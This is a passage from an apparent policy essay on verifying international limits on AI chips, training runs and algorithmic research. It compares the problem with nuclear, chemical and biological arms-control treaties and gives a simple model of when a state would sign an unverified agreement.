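Even a perfect program can examine only the files it receives. A laboratory could submit records of 1,000 permitted experiments and leave out the forbidden ones. Inspectors can close much of this gap if they know how many chips the laboratory has, because they can ask it to account for every hour of computing. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules for computation in data centres were not yet verifiable, but thought that a few years of serious work could make them so. Inspectors could then check experiments on known chips, but not experiments on hidden servers or ideas on a whiteboard.

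### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better technology could worsen the trade-off as well as gradually ease it. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. The agreement would reduce the danger of surprise without limiting AI, and it concerns compute, which is easier to monitor than research.

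Two governments that agree to limits could still get caught in a loop. One fears that the monitoring data will reveal too much. Regular reports on chip use, for instance, might show the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a record of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. That government therefore restricts the data, which leaves the other less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the second country use the uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access and increases the first government's fear of spying.

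AI can speed up the loop because software that finds violations in the data can also find secrets in it. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn from today's records using the software available in five years. So a better monitoring system can reduce the range of agreements both sides would accept.

Daley uses the test-ban debate to show how doubt feeds the loop. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but estimates of how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a complete test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state. Panda and McKeon also warn against this kind of worst-case thinking. It would be particularly hard to avoid in a debate about algorithms, where the worst case is three clever people with a server, which no instrument could rule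 out.

Daley's argument rests on historical comparisons, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good counterexample. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles helped make that treaty possible. Inspectors could measure a missile's neutrons without learning how to build its warhead, so the evidence of compliance was largely separate from the secret. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls filterability. The inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on.

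Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. He also recommends joint tests before governments commit to fixed positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI negotiators would have to work much faster. Daley claims only that these measures would slow the loop down.

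Keeping sensitive information out of checks is even harder for algorithmic research than for chip use. A system can report how many chips are in use without revealing what they were computing, but it has to examine a method to report whether the method is new, even if it does so in a sealed room.

### No stockpile to destroy

By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons under international inspection. Inspectors couldn't verify the destruction of an algorithm in the same way. A company could delete its training code in front of an inspector, but this would prove only that one copy was gone. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a set of data, and code is usually smaller. The engineers would also remember how the code worked. Their skills might fade over years of disuse, as MacKenzie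 and Spinardi suggest for weapon designers, but an inspector couldn't certify that this had happened.

An agreement can do less about a forbidden algorithm than about forbidden chips. Inspectors who find 5,000 forbidden chips can take them away and restore the earlier balance. After finding a forbidden algorithm, they can punish the people responsible and stop further work, but the government that paid for it still knows it. Finding a violation a year late is therefore more serious when it involves research than when it involves chips. Daley makes the same point about training runs, writing that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a run after somebody has copied the model.

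The advantage from hidden research would also build up. Suppose two countries have the same number of chips and promise to stop improving their algorithms. One keeps its promise. The other continues in secret at the threefold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for earlier years. After three years, its software is

3³ = 27

times as efficient. If the agreement then collapses, the cheat starts with 27 times as much effective compute. A small hidden team would probably progress more slowly than the whole field has, but even at half that pace (on a log scale) its advantage would be about fivefold.

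Scher and colleagues propose a separate system for accidental discoveries. Each country would give researchers a secure way to report a restricted discovery so that officials could contain it. The plan is sensible, but someone must decide who may read the reports, because together they would include the discoveries a government would want if it decided to leave the treaty.

Since nobody can destroy the knowledge, the treaty has to control what people need to use it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep chips under supervision instead, because people benefit from running existing AI systems. Under that arrangement, a country that threw out the inspectors could start a large training run much sooner, using every algorithm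 it knew.

### What states accepted on biological weapons

States have sometimes signed agreements they couldn't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. Governments later tried to negotiate one and failed. Daley lists disputes about commercial secrets, biodefence research and export controls as obstacles. Harack and colleagues add that offensive and defensive work are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would have had to look closely at civilian companies.

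The great powers could accept this. The United States and Britain rated biological weapons below chemical ones in military value, and both had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969, before the convention existed.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but didn't understand the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

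The lack of inspections also left the Soviet side without reassurance that the Americans were complying. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. Verification might therefore have weakened one of the motives for cheating as well as making cheating harder.

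This is a discouraging precedent for limits on algorithmic research. The Soviet programme had factories, dangerous germs, a huge staff and a fatal accident, and it still took a defector to reveal how large it was. A team of 20 people looking for a better optimiser would have no factories, germs or huge staff, and couldn't cause an outbreak. The convention still had some value, because most countries have probably kept to it and governments that break it have to hide and deny what they are doing.

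Whether a state will sign an unverified agreement depends on how much it would gain if the other side complied and how much it would lose if the other side cheated. Call the gain B, the loss L and the chance of secret cheating p. Signing is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p) × B > p × L, or p < B / (B + L)

Suppose a country would lose as much from being cheated as it would gain from mutual restraint, as may have been roughly true of biological weapons for countries with a nuclear deterrent. Its government will sign an agreement as long as it thinks cheating is less likely than not. If it puts the chance at 20%, it needs no inspections. If the loss is 20 times the gain, it will sign only if the chance is below about 4.8%. Inspections that find nothing would lower its estimate from 20% to that level only if they had at least an 80% chance of finding a secret programme.

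AI may well be closer to the second case, given its possible strategic value. Daley notes that a country that expects a lasting monopoly has little reason even to accept monitoring. A government that doubts AI will be so decisive might accept much weaker evidence. If negotiators can't agree on this, they could leave out the part they can't verify, as their predecessors did with underground nuclear tests in 1963. Here that would mean limiting chips and training runs but leaving research unrestricted.
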